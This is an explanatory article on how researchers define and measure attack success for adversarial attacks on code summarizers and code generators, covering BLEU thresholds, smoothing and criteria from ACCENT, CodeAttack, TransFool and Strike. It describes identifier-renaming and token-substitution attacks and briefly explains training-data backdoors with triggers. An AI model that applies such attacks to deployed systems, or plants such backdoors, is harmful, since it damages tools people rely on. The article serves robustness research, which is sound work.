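# Defining attack success for adversarial attacks on code summarization and code generation

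## What changes when a code model's output is a text or a program?

A code model is a machine-learning model that reads source code, writes it, or both. Programmers use them to find vulnerabilities, document old code and write new code. An adversarial attack on a code model tries to make it answer badly by making a small change to the input that should not change the right answer. Researchers call the model under attack the victim model. They usually summarize an attack's results in one number, the attack success rate (ASR), the share of examples on which the attack succeeded.

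An attack success rate depends on a success criterion, the rule that decides whether one attack on one example counts as a success. The rule is simple for a model that outputs a label, such as "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable", because the attack succeeds if the label goes from right to wrong. Researchers have more to decide when a model writes a sentence or a program, because its output can be slightly worse, much worse, or just different.

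### Two tasks

In code summarization, a model writes a short description of a piece of code. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation*, give the example of a Java method called `remove`. The programmer's own comment, which serves as the reference summary, reads "removes a member with the specified name from this object". The model's clean output, its summary of the original code, matched that comment word for word. Zhou and colleagues then renamed the method to `delete` and the variable `index` to `index1`. The attacked output was "deletes a refresh from the specified name (does not exist)".

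In code generation, the model receives a prompt and writes a program. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. One prompt contains the first line of a Python function (`def incr_list(l: list):`), a request for the list with its elements incremented by 1, and two examples, one of which turns `[1, 2, 3]` into `[2, 3, 4]`. The model has to write the body, and `return [i + 1 for i in l]` is enough. Each problem has unit tests (7.7 on average) that call the function on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A test for `incr_list` might check that an empty list comes back empty. The program counts as correct if it passes every test.

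### Success for a classifier

Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, attacked a model that predicts a Java method's name from a fixed vocabulary, so each name works as a label. Given a method that sorts an array, the model predicted `sort` with a probability of 98.54%. When they renamed the variable `array` to `ttypes`, it predicted `contains` with 99.97%. When they instead kept the original names and declared an unused variable called `upperhexdigits`, it predicted `escape` with 100%. Both edits are meaning-preserving, so `sort` is still the right label.

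Du, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, write the criterion down. For a classifier $f$, an original input $x$ and a changed input $x^{adv}$, the attack must achieve

$$f(x^{adv}) \neq f(x) = y_{truth}.$$

The definition also requires the changed code to be syntactically correct and to behave exactly as the original did. The right-hand half of the formula restricts the attack to inputs that the model originally classified correctly, because an attack cannot make an answer wrong if it was already wrong.

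The denominator of the attack success rate (ASR) includes only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) reports an ASR of 53.62% on vulnerability prediction against CodeBERT, a model pre-trained on code and English text. CodeBERT's accuracy on the 2,732 test functions was 63.76%, so the 53.62% is a share of at most about 1,742 functions.

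Meaning-preserving edits still affect newer models. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), such edits lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on questions about program execution from 99.24% to around 76.40%, and renaming alone lowered it by about as much. Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy fell less.

### Keeping the right answer fixed

When an attack changes the input, a bad output exposes a fault only if the right answer stayed the same. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed requiring attacks on machine translation to preserve the meaning of the input and destroy the meaning of the output. Replacing "adversarial" with "friendly" in "he's very adversarial" fails this requirement because it changes the input's meaning, so the translation should change too.

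For an attack on a vulnerability classifier, preserving the code's behaviour is enough, because a vulnerable function stays vulnerable whatever its variables are called. Summarization also requires preserving what the names convey. Zhou and colleagues show this with a one-line function, `avg_velocity(distance, time)`, that returns `distance/time`. Renamed to `density(mass, volume)`, it returns `mass/volume`, which is the same division but needs a different comment. Yang and colleagues distinguish the operational meaning of code, which determines how it runs, from its natural meaning, which the names convey to a human reader. A summary draws on both. Zhou and colleagues therefore allow only replacement names that lie close to the original in a learned map of word similarity. For summarization, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) rely on static checks, similarity scores and human judgment in *Towards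 Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, and they do not claim to have established that the changed code behaves identically.

In code generation the attacker changes the prompt, and a reworded prompt may describe a different task. *On the Robustness of Code Generation Techniques* (Mastropaolo, Pascarella and colleagues, 2023) ran two automatic paraphrasing tools on 892 descriptions of Java methods and checked the results by hand. One tool kept the meaning in 666 cases and the other in 688. Without the manual check, about a quarter of the weaker tool's paraphrases would have given the model a different task. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) used milder edits, such as typos, synonyms and new naming styles, and its annotators judged that more than 90% of the changed prompts kept their meaning.

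### An output can change without getting worse

Even if the meaning is preserved, the label-flip formula fails for text, and Du and colleagues drop it for summaries because the output "contains many possibilities". Taken literally, $f(x) = y_{truth}$ requires the clean output to match the programmer's comment word for word. That happened with `remove`, but it would be rare in general, so most examples would drop out of the denominator. If researchers instead count any difference between the clean and attacked outputs as a success, the criterion becomes too loose, because even a change from "removes" to "deletes" counts.

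Mastropaolo and colleagues asked GitHub Copilot, a code-writing assistant, for the 892 methods twice, once with the original description and once with a paraphrase written by hand. Copilot returned different code in 408 cases. The original descriptions produced 112 methods that passed their tests and the paraphrases produced 122. Since 98 methods passed both times, the paraphrases lost 14 working methods and gained 24. The paraphrases were ordinary rewordings, with no search for harmful ones, but if they are treated as an attack, its success rate depends on the criterion. The rate is 46% if any change in the code counts, and 12.5% (14 of 112) if a passing program has to become a failing one. If the attack has to reduce the total number of passes, it failed, because the total rose by 10.

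Some of the 46% may not come from the paraphrases. In *Code Roulette*, Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent four other models the same unaltered prompts, at the setting meant to minimize randomness. On the open-ended tasks they wrote themselves, the resulting programs had a similarity of only about 0.7, where 1 means identical structure.

Changing the prompt can also produce gains in models other than Copilot. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) tested ten models and counted how often results changed from failing to passing (gains) or from passing to failing (losses). There were 0.40 gains for each loss on HumanEval and 0.99 on LiveCodeBench, whose problem statements are longer and partly repeat themselves. The average score on LiveCodeBench therefore barely changed, even though individual results did. Not all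 of the edits preserve meaning, since one of the three types deliberately deletes a requirement (for instance, that the numbers in an array be distinct and positive). The losses are therefore weak evidence of a fault in the models, and the gains are more surprising.

### Scoring a summary with BLEU

Researchers need a score to say that a summary got worse. Most work on attacks uses BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *BLEU* (2002). BLEU measures how many word sequences an output shares with a reference. For each length $n$ from one to four words, $p_n$ is the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, with each sequence credited at most as many times as it occurs there. For the output "the the the the the the the" and the reference "The cat is on the mat", this limit lowers $p_1$ from 1 to 2/7, because "the" occurs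 only twice in the reference.

The score, which many papers call BLEU-4, is the geometric mean of the four shares times a brevity penalty BP:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} \tfrac{1}{4} \log p_n\right) = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

$$\text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \leq r \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ and $r$ are the lengths, in words, of the output and the reference. Without the penalty, a very short output could score well by containing only a few words that are likely to appear in the reference.

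The reference in the Java example is "removes a member with the specified name from this object", and a model might write "removes the member with the specified name".

| Length of sequence | Sequences in the output | Matches | $p_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 7 | 6 (the second "the" earns nothing) | 0.857 |
| 2 words | 6 | 4 | 0.667 |
| 3 words | 5 | 3 | 0.600 |
| 4 words | 4 | 2 ("member with the specified", "with the specified name") | 0.500 |

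The product of the four shares is 0.171, and its fourth root is 0.643. The output has 7 words and the reference has 10, so the brevity penalty is $e^{1-10/7} = 0.651$. BLEU is therefore 0.643 × 0.651, or about 0.42. If no four-word sequence had matched, both $p_4$ and the BLEU score would have been 0, unless the software smooths the counts.

A score of 0.42 out of 1 looks poor for a summary that most programmers would accept. Human translations can also score low. Papineni and colleagues gave the same translations by one person a BLEU score of 0.2571 against two reference translations and 0.3468 against four, because four references contain more acceptable wordings to match. They designed BLEU to compare systems over a whole collection of texts, but an attack criterion applies it to single sentences, where they warn that scores often depart from human judgment.

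### What running the program adds

Tests can check what generated code does, so a correct program can pass even if its text barely resembles the reference. In the study by Mastropaolo and colleagues, Copilot generated a method that left out a redundant check the original programmer had written. The method does the same work and passes its tests, yet it scored only 0.45 on CodeBLEU, a variant of BLEU for code. Chen and colleagues found that the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily on HumanEval problems.

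Tests also help with cases that would be hard to judge from the text. Wang and colleagues gave a model a prompt for a function `remove_lowercase`, which should turn "PYTHon" into "PYTH", and the model wrote a correct one. When they changed the name to `removeLowercase`, the model wrote a function that converts the whole string to lower case. Any test whose input contains a capital letter exposes the error.

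### Five choices inside a success criterion

For text and programs, then, a success criterion bundles several decisions that a label flip makes almost automatically.

1. Which examples are eligible? Excluding cases that were already bad before the attack keeps the attack from getting credit for them.
2. What do researchers compare the attacked output with? They can use a human-written reference, the model's own clean output, or a set of tests. Only the clean output tells them directly whether anything changed.
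3. Which score do they use? BLEU is common for summaries but not always usable. In *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding* (2025), the researchers replaced function names and variables with random strings, held that this invalidates word-overlap scores, and had a language model judge the summaries instead.
4. Where is the threshold? A score runs on a scale, and someone has to say which value, or which fall, counts as failure.
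5. How do results combine over examples and attempts? An attacker who may try hundreds of variants needs only one to work. And a net average lets gains cancel losses, as in the Copilot study.

The choices behind three published criteria are as follows. ReCode picks its changes at random rather than searching for damaging ones, so it is more a robustness benchmark than an attack, but the same five choices apply.

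| Choice | Labels: Yang and colleagues | Summaries: Duan and colleagues | Programs: Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible examples | Correctly classified code with at least one local variable | Code whose clean output has a BLEU-4 above 0 | Every prompt in the benchmark |
| Compared with | The clean label, which is also the true one | The reference summary | Unit tests |
| Score | Same label or different label | BLEU-4 | Passes or fails the tests |
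| Threshold | Any difference | BLEU-4 of 0 | Any failed test |
| Combination | One working variant is enough; share of eligible examples | One working variant is enough; share of eligible examples | The model must succeed on every changed version of a prompt; share of all prompts |

The choice of threshold can also affect which examples are counted. Duan and colleagues set the threshold at 0 and include only examples whose clean output scores above it. If they raised it to 0.1, more attacked outputs would count as failures, but every example with a clean score of 0.1 or less would drop out of the denominator. The ASR would then reflect a weaker standard of damage and a different set of programs.

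## How large a drop in BLEU counts as a successful attack?

The strictest threshold for an attack on a summarizer is a BLEU-4 of 0. Graded criteria require only that the score fall by some amount, measured in points or as a share of the clean score. (Papers on attacks usually multiply BLEU by 100, so 0.42 becomes 42 points.) Published criteria differ in more than the size of the required drop, and some reported success rates use no threshold at all.

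### Damage to the output and change to the input

Researchers who attack code summarizers borrowed a central measure from machine translation. Michel and colleagues wanted attacks to preserve the meaning of the input and destroy the meaning of the output, and they attached a number to each half of that requirement. For the output, they score the model's clean translation and its attacked translation against a reference, using a similarity measure such as BLEU. If the clean translation scores $a$ and the attacked one scores $b$, the relative score decrease is

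$$d_{tgt} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{b}{a}\right).$$

The relative drop in BLEU is the fall divided by the original score, so a fall from 40 to 30 and a fall from 20 to 15 both give 0.25. This makes attacks on different languages easier to compare. Translations from French generally score higher than translations from Czech, so an attack on French can lower BLEU by more points even if it is no more effective.

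The formula also sets the decrease to 0 whenever the score rises, so increases don't offset decreases in the average. If an attack lowers one translation's score from 40 to 20 and raises another's from 20 to 40, the average score stays at 30, but the average decrease is 0.25.

For the input, Michel and colleagues measure the similarity $s_{src}$ between the original sentence $x$ and the changed sentence $\hat{x}$. They add the two numbers:

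$$\mathcal{S} = s_{src}(x, \hat{x}) + d_{tgt}, \qquad \mathcal{S} > 1 \iff d_{tgt} > 1 - s_{src}(x, \hat{x}).$$

If $\mathcal{S}$ is above 1, the attack destroyed more of the output's meaning than of the input's. They recommend reporting both parts, and adding the sum only when someone needs a single number.

They scored both the source and the output with chrF, which compares sequences of characters and so gives a misspelt word partial credit. One attack misspelt three words of the French sentence "Ils le réinvestissent directement en engageant plus de procès", leaving a source similarity of 0.81. The output changed from "They direct it directly by engaging more cases" to "de plus.", a relative decrease in chrF of 0.84. The two values add up to 1.65, so the attack clearly succeeded.

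Another attack misspelt two words of "C'était en Juillet 1969". The sentence is so short that two typos lowered its similarity to 0.54, although a French reader would still understand it. The output changed from "This was in July 1969." to "This is. in 1969.", which loses the month. The reference was "This is from July, 1969.", and the attacked output scored no worse against it than the clean output. The decrease is therefore 0, and the sum of similarity and decrease is 0.54, so the attack counts as a failure even though it visibly damaged the translation.

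Accounting for how much an attack changes the input can reverse a comparison between attacks. Against one French-to-English model, substituting the words predicted to do the most damage lowered the output score by 25.6% on average, and misspelling words lowered it by 23.6%. The misspelt sentences stayed closer to the originals, with a similarity of 0.87 against 0.74. Adding the similarity to the fractional drop in score gives an average of 1.10 for the misspelling attack and just below 1 for the more damaging word substitutions.

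The criterion works poorly for code. If an attacker only renames variables and the researcher treats the change as fully meaning-preserving, $s_{src}$ is 1 and any decrease pushes the sum above 1. With a similarity of 0.95, a loss of just over 5% is enough. The required loss shrinks as the attacker preserves the input better, and at a similarity of 1 even the trivial wording changes that a graded threshold should exclude count as successes.

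### An average loss reported as a success rate

Zhou and colleagues took over the relative decrease for their attack on code summarizers, which they named ACCENT. They left out the source similarity and looked instead at whether the changed program compiles. Their paper defines three quantities:

$$rd = \frac{\text{BLEU}(y) - \text{BLEU}(y')}{\text{BLEU}(y)}, \qquad vr = \frac{\text{programs that compile}}{\text{all changed programs}}, \qquad sr = rd \times vr.$$

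Here $y$ is the clean output, $y'$ is the attacked output, and both BLEU scores are computed against the reference summary. The first quantity is the relative degradation and the second is the valid rate. Zhou and colleagues call their product the success rate.

For each name in a program, ACCENT takes the five most similar names from the whole dataset and picks the one that lowers BLEU the most. It then ranks the program's names, favoring those whose replacement lowers BLEU more and those more closely related to the program as a whole, and replaces the top two or three. This produces a changed version of every test program, but the procedure doesn't include a check for whether the attack on each program worked.

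The headline figures come from averages over the test set. On Java, a summarizer built on the Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, had a BLEU of 44.58 on the original programs and 13.23 after ACCENT replaced up to two names in each. The relative degradation is

$$\frac{44.58 - 13.23}{44.58} = \frac{31.35}{44.58} = 70.32\%.$$

All the changed programs compiled, so the valid rate is 100% and the "success rate" is also 70.32%.

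The attack success rate can't be calculated from the drop in average BLEU alone. Suppose every clean summary scored 44.58 and the average after the attack was 13.23, a drop of 70.32%. Every summary might have fallen to 13.23, or 70.32% of them might have fallen to 0 while the rest did not change. If success means losing more than half the score, the attack success rate is 100% in the first case and 70.32% in the second. It could be as low as about 41%, if that share of the summaries fell to 0 and the others stayed just above half their original score. If success means a BLEU of 0, the rate in the first case is 0%.

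The valid rate matters more for the simplest baseline, which picks both the names to replace and their replacements at random. This baseline lowered the same model's BLEU to 27.38, a relative degradation of 38.58%. Only 30.82% of its changed programs compiled, so its "success rate" is 0.3858 × 0.3082, or 11.89%. ACCENT lowered BLEU by less than twice as much as random renaming, but its "success rate" is about six times as high, mostly because more of its changed programs compiled.

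Penalizing broken programs is reasonable, but the product is a crude way to do it. It equals the loss from working programs only if working and broken programs lost the same amount. A researcher could instead count every program that does not compile as a failed attack, but would then need a threshold for those that do.

The ACCENT paper's results are best quoted from its tables, because its text misreports one of them. The text gives 37.77% as the drop in BLEU for a model called CSCG on Python, but that figure is for a competing attack. Under ACCENT, CSCG's BLEU fell from 30.82 to 11.90, a 61.39% drop.

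### A threshold with no published value

Jha and Reddy (2023), in *CodeAttack*, do define success for each example. For a victim model $F$, an input $x$ and a changed input $x^{adv}$, they require

$$Q(F(x)) - Q(F(x^{adv})) \geq \phi,$$

where $Q$ is BLEU for summaries and CodeBLEU for generated code. This is an absolute threshold: φ is a number of points, whatever the clean score was.

The attack hides the program's tokens one at a time to find those that most influence the output. It then tries replacing them with tokens that a language model suggests. The search stops at the first variant that lowers BLEU by φ points while staying similar enough to the original, and the attack returns that variant as a success. φ therefore sets both what counts as a success and when the search stops. Raising φ should produce fewer successes, each with a larger drop, so readers need to know its value to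 interpret the success rate or the average drop.

Jha and Reddy give no value for φ, and they define their success percentage only as the share of successful attacks "as measured by" the drop. They do give the other settings. The attack considers 50 suggestions for each token, may change at most 40% of the tokens, and must keep a similarity of at least 0.5 to the original. A reader who wants the value of φ would have to look for it in their released code.

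One of their results gives a rough upper limit for φ. Of the attacks on CodeBERT's summaries of Java code, 73.70% succeeded, and the average BLEU fell by 2.96 points. If the failed attacks did not raise scores on average, the successful ones lowered them by at most about 4 points on average (2.96 / 0.737), so φ cannot have been higher than that. CodeBERT's average BLEU without an attack was 17.65, so many of these successes may have been fairly small losses. Under Zhou and colleagues' definition, the same result would be a success rate of at most 17% (2.96 / 17.65).

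### Losing half the clean score

*TransFool* (2023), which attacks translation models, counts a changed sentence as a success if its translation scores less than half the BLEU of the original translation. The search has a stricter target and stops when the score falls to 40% of the original or lower, or after 500 rounds. An attack that reaches the 500-round limit at 45% therefore still counts as a success.

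The reason for choosing half is hard to find. *TransFool* cites Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, but they count a high BLEU ratio as success, not a low one, because they apply it to attacks that try to remove one word from a translation and leave the rest alone. For attacks that only try to make a translation worse, they report just the BLEU score after the attack. They also argue against judging attackers on that task, because translation models were so brittle that random typos did nearly as much damage as carefully chosen ones.

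A different cutoff can noticeably change the success rate. Sadrizadeh, Barbier and colleagues (2023), in *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models*, generated 100 variants of each sentence and kept the one that lowered BLEU the most. By the half-BLEU rule, about 72% of their attacks on an English-to-French model succeeded. They also plotted the success rate at other thresholds, and with the same attack settings, more than 90% of the changed sentences lost over 30% of their BLEU. Lowering the cutoff from 50% to 30% therefore adds some 18 percentage points to the success rate. A plot like this is more useful than a rate at one threshold because readers can apply their own.

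A stated threshold also makes it possible to compare the share of successes with the average loss, and they can diverge widely. *TransFool* tested its attack and an older word-replacement attack called WSLS against the same translation model:

| Translation from English | Attack | Relative decrease in BLEU | Share losing more than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| To French | TransFool | 0.58 | 70.19% |
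| To French | WSLS | 0.58 | 56.21% |
| To Chinese | TransFool | 0.71 | 63.27% |
| To Chinese | WSLS | 0.72 | 40.00% |

On Chinese, WSLS did very slightly more damage by the first measure but succeeded far less often by the second. Its 0.72 cannot be a plain average over sentences, because the average would be only 0.70 even if 40% of the sentences had lost their entire BLEU score and the other 60% had each lost half. Some sentences must count more than others, as they do when researchers compute BLEU over a whole collection. If the two attacks had been reported the way Zhou and colleagues report ACCENT, they would have looked equally successful.

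The half-BLEU rule does not account for the change to the input. In one of *TransFool*'s examples, the attack replaced "Oregon" with "Quebec". A correct translation then has to mention Quebec, so it loses BLEU against a reference about Oregon. The model's translation of the altered sentence also left out "The most eager is". Only this omission is a model error, but the rule counts both losses.

The sum that Michel and colleagues proposed can correct for this, but the result depends on how similarity is measured. In a variant of the experiment, *TransFool* replaced BLEU with BLEURT, a score from a model trained to predict human ratings. The relative decrease in BLEURT was 0.56. BLEURT also put the similarity between original and changed sentences at 0.64, for a sum of 1.20. A different measure of sentence similarity gave 0.85, for a sum of 1.41. The attack passes the threshold of 1 either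 way, but by about twice the margin with the second measure. The success rate changed little, with 72.60% of the sentences losing more than half their BLEURT score, against 69.38% for BLEU in the main experiment. Because the attack targeted a different score each time, these rates don't show whether the two scores agree on the same outputs.

### Thresholds since 2025

Researchers working on code summarizers have not recently agreed on how large a partial drop in BLEU counts as success. For their September 2026 attack, Duan and colleagues count an attempt as successful only if BLEU-4 falls to 0, and they cite four earlier papers for this rule.

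*Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) does use a graded drop, but to judge whether an attack might be noticed. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants examples in the training data so that the trained model gives a chosen output whenever a certain trigger appears. The attack succeeds if the trigger produces that output. The researchers also track BLEU-4, because generally worse summaries could give the backdoor away, and they treat any drop of more than 5% as noticeable. The half-BLEU rule requires a drop ten times as large, so damage that a researcher would notice can still fall far short of a successful attack under that rule.

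None of these papers derives its threshold from examples of good and bad outputs. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) comes closer by basing its threshold on paraphrases. The attacker in that paper wants the translation to carry a chosen meaning, such as "shame on you". The researchers had ChatGPT-4 write six paraphrases of each target, such as "you should be ashamed of yourself", and measured how similar each was to the original wording. The lowest of these similarities is the threshold an output must reach to count as a success.

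The same idea could work in reverse for summaries. A researcher would collect several acceptable wordings of the reference summary, score each one, and require the attacked output to score below the lowest-scoring one. BLEU would be a poor choice here because an acceptable wording can easily share no four-word sequence with the reference. That wording would score 0, and no attacked output could score lower.

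### Points or percentages

The choice between an absolute and a relative threshold matters most when clean scores vary widely. The table gives the attacked scores that would count as a success under four rules, for one summary with a clean BLEU of 10 and another with a clean BLEU of 60.

| Rule | Clean score 10 | Clean score 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Lose at least 5 points | 5 or lower (50% lost) | 55 or lower (8% lost) |
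| Lose at least 20 points | Impossible | 40 or lower (33% lost) |
| Lose more than half | Below 5 | Below 30 |
| Fall to 0 | 0 (10 points lost) | 0 (60 points lost) |

With a small absolute threshold, such as 5 BLEU points, an attack on a strong summary can count as successful too easily, since a fall from 60 to 55 may come from one changed word. But if the threshold is as large as 20 points, an attack can never succeed on a summary that starts at 10. If such examples stay in the denominator, they lower the maximum possible attack success rate, and a poor model can look robust simply because its scores were already low.

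A relative threshold measures the drop as a proportion of the clean score, which can give odd results. With a 50% threshold, a fall from 10 to 4.9 counts as a success and a fall from 60 to 31 counts as a failure, although the second is nearly six times as many points. A fall from 60 to 29 also counts as a success, although the attacked summary still scores almost three times as high as the summary that started at 10 did before its attack. When the clean score is low, the summary may already have been useless, so halving its score shows little. If the clean score is 0, the relative decrease is undefined.

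For a summarizer, a relative threshold seems the better default, provided the researcher excludes examples with very low clean scores. It at least keeps a single changed word in a good summary from counting as a success. But the researcher then also needs to state the minimum clean score.

The choice can also change which model looks more robust. These are the average BLEU scores that Zhou and colleagues report for five Java summarizers before and after ACCENT replaced up to two names in each program:

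| Summarizer | Clean | Attacked | Points lost | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (an older design that reads code as a sequence) | 35.47 | 13.08 | 22.39 | 63.12% |
| GNN (also uses the program's structure) | 39.41 | 16.44 | 22.97 | 58.28% |
| Transformer | 44.58 | 13.23 | 31.35 | 70.32% |
| CSCG (learns to summarize and to generate code together) | 42.39 | 8.85 | 33.54 | 79.12% |
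| Rencos (looks up similar programs) | 44.00 | 40.68 | 3.32 | 7.55% |

The GNN lost slightly more points than the LSTM but a smaller share of its score, so which of the two ranks as more robust depends on the measure. The Transformer lost more than the LSTM on both measures, mostly because it started with a higher score. After the attack, the Transformer and the LSTM score almost the same (13.23 and 13.08), so someone who has to use one of them under attack would have no reason to prefer the LSTM. Rencos does far better than the other models on every measure.

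A one-point drop in BLEU can also mean different things in different papers. *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (2021) notes that earlier papers used many variants of BLEU, which can give different scores to the same summary. One difference is smoothing, which keeps the score from being 0 when a summary has no four-word match with the reference. A common method adds 1 to both the number of matches and the total number of sequences, for sequences of two or more words.

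For the earlier reference, "removes a member with the specified name from this object", an attack might change the output from "removes the member with the specified name" to "removes the member with this name". The new output shares no three-word or four-word sequence with the reference.

| | Clean score | Attacked score | Points lost | Relative decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without smoothing | 41.9 | 0 | 41.9 | 100% |
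| With smoothing | 45.8 | 18.4 | 27.4 | 59.7% |

This small rewording lowers BLEU by more than half, with or without smoothing. If a successful attack required a drop of at least 30 points, or of at least 60%, the rewording would qualify only without smoothing.

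## What does a BLEU score of zero show?

Changing "with the specified name" to "with this name", as in the last example, would also pass the strictest test, a BLEU of 0, but again only without smoothing. Researchers who use that test don't have to choose how large a drop in BLEU counts as success, but they still have to choose a version of BLEU. Depending on the version, a zero means either that a few words changed or that the summary has nothing in common with the reference.

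### Where the rule comes from

In 2023, Du and colleagues compared five attacks, counting an attack on a summarizer as successful if the BLEU score between the attacked output and the reference summary was 0. They credit this rule to Zeng, Tan and colleagues, who compared eight code models and then attacked them in *An Extensive Study on Pre-trained Models for Program Understanding and Generation* (2022).

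The rule does not appear in that earlier paper. Its attack algorithm replaces names one after another and stops when the changed program "can fool the model", but Zeng and colleagues never define what fooling a summarizer means. They report the average BLEU-4 after the attack. For CodeBERT, it fell by 87.71%, from 18.72 to 2.30, when they replaced names with random words. As with ACCENT, we cannot tell from the average loss how many attacks succeeded.

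The threshold of zero may come from a default setting in TextAttack, a library for attacking language models. Zeng and colleagues follow TextAttack in describing their attacks as combinations of search and replacement methods. The library includes a goal called `MinimizeBleu`, which treats an attack as complete once BLEU falls to a target value, 0 by default. Their paper does not name the goal they used, so this origin is plausible but unconfirmed.

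In September 2026, Duan and colleagues wrote the rule as a formula for their attack, which they call Strike:

$$\text{BLEU-4}(\mathcal{M}(x'), s) \leq \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon = 0.$$

Here $\mathcal{M}(x')$ is the attacked output and $s$ is the reference summary. Since BLEU is never negative, the score has to be exactly 0.

Of the four papers that Duan and colleagues cite for the "established" criterion, only the one by Du and colleagues is a clear precedent. Duan and colleagues themselves say that CODA, the attack from another of the papers, cannot be applied to summarization, and that ITGen, from a third, has public code only for clone detection (deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing). The fourth paper, by Yang and colleagues, introduced the renaming attack ALERT, for which Du and colleagues list only classification tasks.

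Researchers still have practical reasons to use a BLEU score of zero as the criterion for success. They don't have to justify choosing a cutoff of 50% over one of 30%. The attack either succeeds or fails on each program, so the search can stop at the first success and the successes can be counted. Duan and colleagues also want their success rates to be comparable with those of earlier attacks, though they concede that the criterion is lexical and may miss changes in meaning.

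The rule also requires a reference summary during the attack itself, because Strike chooses edits by how much they lower BLEU-4. An attacker who targets undocumented code has no reference to score against. Duan and colleagues therefore present Strike as offline robustness testing and don't claim that it could attack a deployed service in this form.

### How smoothing changes the meaning of zero

Without smoothing, BLEU-4 is 0 whenever no four-word sequence matches, even if many shorter ones do. This rarely matters when researchers score a whole test set at once. *Code to Comment "Translation"* (Gros, Sezhiyan and colleagues, 2020) explains that the original method pools the counts from all examples, so a single four-word match anywhere keeps the share of matching four-word sequences above 0. An attack criterion scores one summary at a time, and a short summary can easily have no four-word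 match.

The table compares the earlier reference, "removes a member with the specified name from this object", with a correct paraphrase, "deletes the named member from this object". The last column uses the add-one method described earlier, which changes only the shares for sequences of two or more words.

| Length of sequence | Matches | Share without smoothing | Share with add-one smoothing |
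|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 5 of 7 | 5/7 | 5/7 |
| 2 words | 2 of 6 | 2/6 | 3/7 |
| 3 words | 1 of 5 ("from this object") | 1/5 | 2/6 |
| 4 words | 0 of 4 | 0 | 1/5 |

Without smoothing, the last row makes the score 0. With smoothing, the product of the shares is 1/49 and its fourth root is 0.378. The brevity penalty is 0.651, as in the earlier seven-word example, so BLEU is 0.246, or 24.6 points.

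Suppose the model's clean output was "removes the member with the specified name", which scored about 42 points, and the attack changed it to this paraphrase. The attack would count as a complete success under the zero rule without smoothing, even though both sentences describe the method correctly.

Without smoothing, any output shorter than four words scores 0 because it contains no four-word sequence. "Removes a member" scores 0 although all its words match the reference in order. If the reference were "returns the name", even an exact copy would score 0.

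The unsmoothed score also has a gap just above 0. A four-word match contains two three-word matches, three two-word matches and four single-word matches. Against the ten-word reference, an output of four to ten words therefore scores at least 22 points if it has any four-word match, and 0 if it has none. Raising $\epsilon$ from 0 to 0.2 would not change the verdict for any of these outputs. For short summaries, requiring a BLEU of 0 is closer to a yes-or-no test for a shared four-word phrase than to a threshold on a gradual scale.

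The same rule tests for something different under other versions of BLEU. *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* describes six versions that researchers have used to score code summaries. The table shows the paraphrase's scores under the textbook formula and three of those six versions.

| What the formula does about missing matches | Score of the paraphrase (out of 100) | When the score is exactly 0 |
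|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No four-word sequence matches |
| Adds a tiny constant to the counts (BLEU-RC) | 0.004 | Never, though it may round to 0 |
| Adds 1 for sequences of two or more words (BLEU-CN) | 24.6 | No single word matches |
| Adds 1 for every length (BLEU-NCS) | 24.9 | Never |

No attack could succeed under BLEU-NCS. Under BLEU-CN, an attack would count as failed if the output shared only the word "the" with its reference.

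Du and colleagues take a zero to mean that the attacked output "does not match the reference summary at all", which would be right for BLEU-CN. Duan and colleagues take it to mean a loss of four-word overlap, which is right for the unsmoothed formula. Du and colleagues also describe the attacked summaries as completely irrelevant compared with the models' original outputs. Their criterion cannot support this under any version of BLEU, because it never compares the attacked output with the original one.

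### Which version the attacks compute

None of the three papers names the smoothing method used for its attack scores, so it is unclear which version of BLEU each attack used. Most of the indirect evidence points to the unsmoothed formula.

The TextAttack goal calls a sentence-level BLEU function from NLTK, a Python library for language processing, without passing a smoothing method. The goal treats any score up to $10^{-10}$ as 0. The code also passes the two texts in reverse order, so the model's output serves as the reference. This can change scores above 0, but it doesn't affect whether the texts share a four-word sequence.

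The code for ordinary evaluation doesn't show whether Zeng and colleagues used this function to score their attacks. The GitHub user isHuangXin posted a copy of their main repository as *ISSTA22-CodeStudy*, and its README lists the code for ordinary evaluation but refers readers to a separate package for the attacks. (That package is called CodeAttack, but it is a different project from Jha and Reddy's attack of the same name.)

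The reported scores are more informative. With add-one smoothing, a seven-word output that shares just one word with a ten-word reference scores 10.5 points. Zeng and colleagues report an average of 2.30 for CodeBERT after random renaming. For GraphCodeBERT, a related model, the average was 0.41 after a version of the attack that tried more replacements. If these scores were smoothed this way, more than three quarters of CodeBERT's outputs must have shared no words with their references, unless the outputs were much shorter than the references. That is hard to believe of English comments about code, which Gros and colleagues found to be highly repetitive, with many opening with phrases like "returns the".

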